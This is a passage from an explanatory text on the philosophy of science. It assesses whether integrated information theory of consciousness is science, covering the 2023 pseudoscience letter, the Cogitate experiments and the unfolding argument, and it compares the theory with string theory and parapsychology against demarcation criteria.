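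Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a brain, because there are too many ways to cut it into two parts. A system of *n* elements has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such cuts, which is 511 for ten elements but about 4 × 10⁹⁰ for the 302 neurons of a small worm that biologists often study. The theory also has strange consequences. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, even if it did nothing useful. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

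In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called the integrated information theory of consciousness pseudoscience. They were responding to news reports that presented it as a leading theory that experiments had tested. They argued that the experiments had tested only a few additional claims about the brain, and that the label was right until someone could test the theory as a whole. Some signatories had developed rival theories, so the letter is an example of what Gieryn called boundary-work, though their argument may still be right.

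#### A test that both sides designed

The experiments compared integrated information theory with the global neuronal workspace theory. According to the workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, using areas at the front. Supporters of each theory agreed in advance which results would count against it. This is a practical way to limit the Duhem problem, because it is harder to blame an auxiliary hypothesis afterwards if you accepted it beforehand.

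The Cogitate Consortium ran the experiments and published the results in *Nature* in April 2025. It recorded the brain activity of 256 people in three ways while they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Tononi's side expected areas at the back of the brain to stay active and synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. Some of these areas stayed active, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation. The rival theory implied a burst of activity at the front when a picture disappeared, and the researchers mostly did not find this. Both theories therefore had some success and an important failure. A defender of Tononi's theory can say that the electrodes covered too little of the brain to detect the synchronisation, which researchers can check with better recordings.

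*Nature Neuroscience* had published an exchange about the letter the month before. The critics argued in more detail that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues answered that the critics were assuming a rival view, that consciousness consists in performing certain computations. In a third article, Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth argued that the field should move beyond such labels.

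#### Is the core untestable?

If the critics mean only that nobody can test the central claim without auxiliary hypotheses, their objection would also exclude Newton's laws from science. Duhem made the same point about physical theories in general.

Adrien Doerig and colleagues published a better argument in 2019. According to integrated information theory, a network whose signals travel only forwards, never in loops, has a Φ of zero and is not conscious. But for any network with loops, one can in principle construct a network without them that gives the same responses to the same inputs over any limited time. Both would give the same answer to "Are you conscious?" Researchers ultimately rely on what people say and do to find out what they experience, so they could never confirm from behaviour the theory's claim that the network without loops lacks experience.

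This argument shows that nobody can directly test what the theory implies about such networks. But the same difficulty affects any theory that says consciousness depends on internal structure and not only on behaviour. A supporter can also reply that scientists often test a theory where they can and then apply it where they cannot, as physicists do when they use general relativity to describe the inside of a black hole. That reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on how well the theory does where tests are possible. So far, tests in the brain have had mixed results, which give weak support to the theory's claims about logic gates.

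The theory has at least led to useful research. It inspired a method in which doctors send a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain and measure how complex the response is. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues used it on 38 patients who showed minimal signs of consciousness, and it correctly identified 36 as conscious. Lakatos would give the theory only limited credit for this, since other theories also lead us to expect a complex response in a conscious brain.

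Calling the theory pseudoscience was a mistake. Its supporters named results that would count against it and helped look for them, whereas creationists evade such tests. The charge would be more reasonable if the supporters now ignored the missing synchronisation. The critics do have a good case that some of the theory's central claims are, for now, metaphysics in the sense Popper applied to ancient atomism.

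### The verdicts compared

The table applies the main criteria to the three cases. Several entries are judgements on which reasonable people could differ.

| Criterion | String theory | Parapsychology | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability (Popper's logical condition) | Definite versions pass, but the decisive tests are out of reach | Specific claims pass, and Bem's failed its test | Claims about the brain pass; claims about other systems may not |
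| Accepting refutations (Popper's rules) | Doubtful: theorists can switch versions | Some researchers do, others make excuses | Yes so far |
| Puzzle-solving (Kuhn) | Mathematical puzzles, but no successful predictions about nature | Fails | Partly passes |
| Progress (Lakatos) | Theoretical but not empirical | Better methods, but no reliable effect | Some, though rivals share much of the credit |
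| Several criteria | Strong theory, weak evidence | Weak theory, weak evidence | Detailed theory, mixed evidence |
| Community | Passes | Has institutions, but most scientists reject its claims | Divided |

The verdicts diverge because the criteria apply to different things. Popper's logical condition applies to statements, so it admits a precise claim about precognition even though the claim is false. Lakatos's criterion applies to a research programme's record over time, and string theory's record counts against it however good its mathematics is. Community-based criteria apply to people and institutions, which can work well while a theory is untested or be divided while researchers are testing it. Astrology does badly on all three, so it hardly matters which one a philosopher considers fundamental. The choice matters more for string theory, which has an open community but no decisive tests,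 and for parapsychology, which has good tests but no reliable effect.
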